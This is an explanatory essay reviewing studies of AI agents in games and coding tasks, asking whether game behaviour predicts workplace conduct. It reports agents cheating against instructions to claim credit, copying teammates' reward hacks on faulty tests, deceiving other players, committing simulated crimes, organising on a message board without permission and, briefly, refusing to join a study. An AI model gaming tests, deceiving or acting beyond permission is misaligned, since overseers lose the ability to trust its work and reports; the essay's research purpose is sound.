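DeepMind had asked the agents to collaborate, but the scoring made them compete. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem closed permanently once an agent had solved it, so honest agents kept losing problems to those that cheated. Nine agents cheated without much hesitation, and five more cheated after first refusing. Another 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed the trick. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 cheated, or 37%.

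One agent that changed its mind had seen others cheat without consequences and concluded that the warning was a bluff. The protesters alerted colleagues, filed bug reports and called for the cheaters to lose their credit. One stopped work until the organisers restored order. Nobody read the complaints during the run. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in other independent runs.

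The cheating was more serious than breaking a pact in Agent Island, because the agents that cheated disobeyed the people who had assigned the work. Even a perfect test of Gemini could have predicted only what share of the agents would cheat, since the same model ran both the agents that cheated and those that protested.

### How one cheat leads to another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar problem in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly.

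When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Even this difference between companies may not carry over to another coding test. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Either the different model versions or the different tasks could explain the reversal.

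Vaid also tested whether cheating carries over from one task to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect came from the conversation the agent was in. A player's betrayals in Agent Island might likewise depend more on that game's history than on the model.

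Groups of agents have also caused trouble outside planned experiments on teamwork. Del Giudice and colleagues cite METR's August 2026 finding that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had organised themselves on a message board without permission. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from this and other incidents that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group. That is a good reason to test agents in groups, but it doesn't show that an elimination game is the right test.

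### A game and a coding task that disagree

Some of the models in Vaid's experiments also played *Four Bridges*, the game in which only one of four agents knows which room is deadly. The informed agent isn't told to deceive anyone, but the eight models deceived the others in 73% of runs, counting runs where the agent kept quiet and left others in danger. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest rate, at 6%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived the others in every run.

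GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour in this game did not predict its conduct in coding. It was among the most honest players, but in Vaid's experiments it cheated 58% of the time after seeing one accepted cheat and 17% of the time after seeing none. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in those experiments, although Opus 5, an earlier version, always deceived the other players in *Four Bridges*.

The comparison is rough, because Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are different models and hiding a fact from a rival isn't the same as breaking a user's rule. But it fits the view that a model can be ruthless towards competitors and still obey the person it works for, and that kindness to competitors doesn't rule out cutting corners.

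### Emergence World

Emergence AI's simulated societies, where crime varied sharply between models, are somewhere between a game and a job. According to Live Science, the company compares ordinary tests to exams because they are short and tidy. Its own platform can run for weeks or months, covers more than 40 virtual environments and gives the agents live news and weather. The researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personalities. That may be true of some agents, but the society of agents running on Grok collapsed within only four days.

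Even with longer runs and live news, the crime rate depends on the rules Emergence AI chose, what it let the agents do to one another and which acts it counted as crimes. A world with a command for stealing will record more theft than one without it, whichever model is playing. The results are therefore better evidence of how models differ under those rules than of how often any of them would commit a crime elsewhere. The company claims that this is the best way to learn about real behaviour, but supporting that claim would require comparing the results with real behaviour.

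### Forced votes and avoidable conflicts

Models working as agents sabotaged and deceived one another over a routine programming job, with no *Survivor* story to imitate. This makes it hard to dismiss conflict in Agent Island as mere imitation of a television show. But the agents' conflicts had different causes from those in the game, and the agents had ways to get out of them that Agent Island's players lack.

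| Setting | Source of the conflict | Honest way out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Island | One player must leave each round | None, since everyone has to vote against somebody |
| Anthropic's shared server | Orders that couldn't all succeed | Agree on a truce or ask a person |
| DeepMind's mathematics problems | Credit only for the first accepted proof | Keep working honestly and report the flaw |
| Vaid's programming problems | A test that no correct program could pass | Stop and report the faulty test |

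Agent Island could make some models look worse than they are. Mythos 5 nearly always found a truce on the shared server, but in Agent Island it would have to vote against somebody in every round. The game could also miss dangerous behaviour, because its players can only talk and vote. A model that keeps every pact in the game might still disable a colleague's account when it has the power to.

Behaviour in the game probably predicts behaviour better in jobs where only one side can win, such as agents bidding for the same contract, than in ordinary teamwork. Even in those jobs, a bidder may have to deal with the same rivals again next month.

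### Whether models notice the test

A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would at work because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses both possibilities. The institute put models into simulated computer environments, and most of the models considered, in most of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They often reasoned as if the services were real at one point and simulated at another, so the runs can't be sorted cleanly into those where the model knew the services were simulated and those where it didn't.

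The rules of Agent Island openly describe a game, so players may lie more freely than they would at work.

An agent that notices a test doesn't always stay silent or behave well for show. One of DeepMind's agents guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to see who would cheat, and demanded that the organisers punish the cheats. It might have objected without making that guess, so this doesn't show how the guess affected its behaviour.

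*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) offers a way to measure the problem. The institute took records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave models the same tasks in two test environments. Some tasks may look like tests even in real use, and if a model is equally suspicious of them in the test environment, the test can still represent real work fairly well. If the model becomes suspicious only in the test environment, something about that environment is revealing that it is a test. Researchers can't make this comparison with Agent Island because no real job consists of voting out colleagues.

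### What changes when the stakes or instructions do

Murphy acknowledges that higher stakes might change how models behave, and *Four Bridges* tested one version of this. In the basic game, a player who enters the deadly room loses one point. When the researchers told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, the rate of deception changed clearly in only one of the eight models. When they instead told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, the rate fell sharply in six.

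Perhaps silence was less attractive once the others had a reason to be suspicious. If so, the chance of exposure mattered more than the harm to others, at least in a game where nobody really dies. The experiment didn't offer the informed agent a bigger prize, so it can't show how a prize would affect behaviour in Agent Island.

Changing the instructions has clearer effects. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, compared two prompts across games designed to tempt players into six kinds of behaviour, including betrayal and sabotage. One prompt told players to play to win. The other also told them to explore how the game really worked and not to assume that the written rules were complete. The exploration prompt raised the average rate of attempts from 47.3% to 57.1%, and attempts at betrayal rose by 12.9 percentage points. The average gap between models hardly changed. Games may therefore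 be more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they will misbehave, although the models' order could have changed even if the average gap didn't.

Gu and colleagues also changed the games' rules, opponents and briefings, which raised attempts at the six behaviours by 10.9 points on average (4.2 to 18.1). The estimate for betrayal alone was 9.4 points, but with only eight games to compare, the interval ran from −15 to 32, so the true effect could be large or negative. The study left out Claude models because they refused to take part. The researchers warn that findings from games may not carry over to real settings.

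A single sentence can also change how agents behave at work. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating, but much less once the system had approved a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, and 82% did when it showed that the cheat had passed. Like DeepMind's agents, they seem to have paid more attention to what the system accepted than to what it prohibited.

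Findings about causes like these may carry over from games to work more easily than a model's score. The family labels that split groups in the voting games of Del Giudice and colleagues also split groups answering hard science questions. In tasks that required cooperation, the labels cut the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%. Someone running a team of agents could act on that by hiding the labels, without knowing how any model ranks.

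### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could start by measuring how often each of about 40 models from many companies breaks pacts in Agent Island. Before comparing these rates with behaviour at work, they should check whether a model's rate in half of its games predicts its rate in the other half. If it doesn't, it can't predict behaviour at work either.

The same models would then do a job in which promises arise naturally. For example, two agents working for different users might share a computing cluster that has enough capacity for both if they take turns. They would agree on a schedule, and then one user would move a deadline earlier, so that their agent could no longer meet it on that schedule. The agent could renegotiate, ask its user what to do, miss the deadline or take the other agent's time. Researchers would count how often it broke the agreement without warning,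 and how often it misled the other agent or its own user about what it had done.

Every model should face the same set of partners, and the tasks should come from records of real work so that researchers can check whether the models suspect a test, as the AI Security Institute did. Some runs should have more at stake for the users, and some should instruct the models to keep agreements. Agent Island should have matching versions of these runs. The people judging the work shouldn't know how the models behaved in the game.

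The experiment would mainly test whether broken pacts in the game predict broken agreements at work for models left out of the original analysis, and whether they do so better than Epoch AI's ability index. With 40 models, it would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.14, the average in the human studies, would take about 400 models, but one that weak would be of little use for choosing between models.

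The work would be expensive. Anthropic's server experiment used three agents for up to four hours in each of 120 runs, or as many as 1,440 agent-hours per model. Shorter jobs would reduce the cost, and if the game predicted the results, later models might only need to play the game.

A smaller experiment could test whether behaviour in the game and behaviour at work share a cause. *Four Bridges* reports that adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as it ran reduced its deception to 0%, and that training it to be honest reduced it to 6%. Someone could make the same changes and then run the model in both Agent Island and the cluster job. If it broke fewer promises in both, the game would be measuring something that also matters at work. If it improved only in the game, a company choosing an agent would do better to test it on the company's own tasks.
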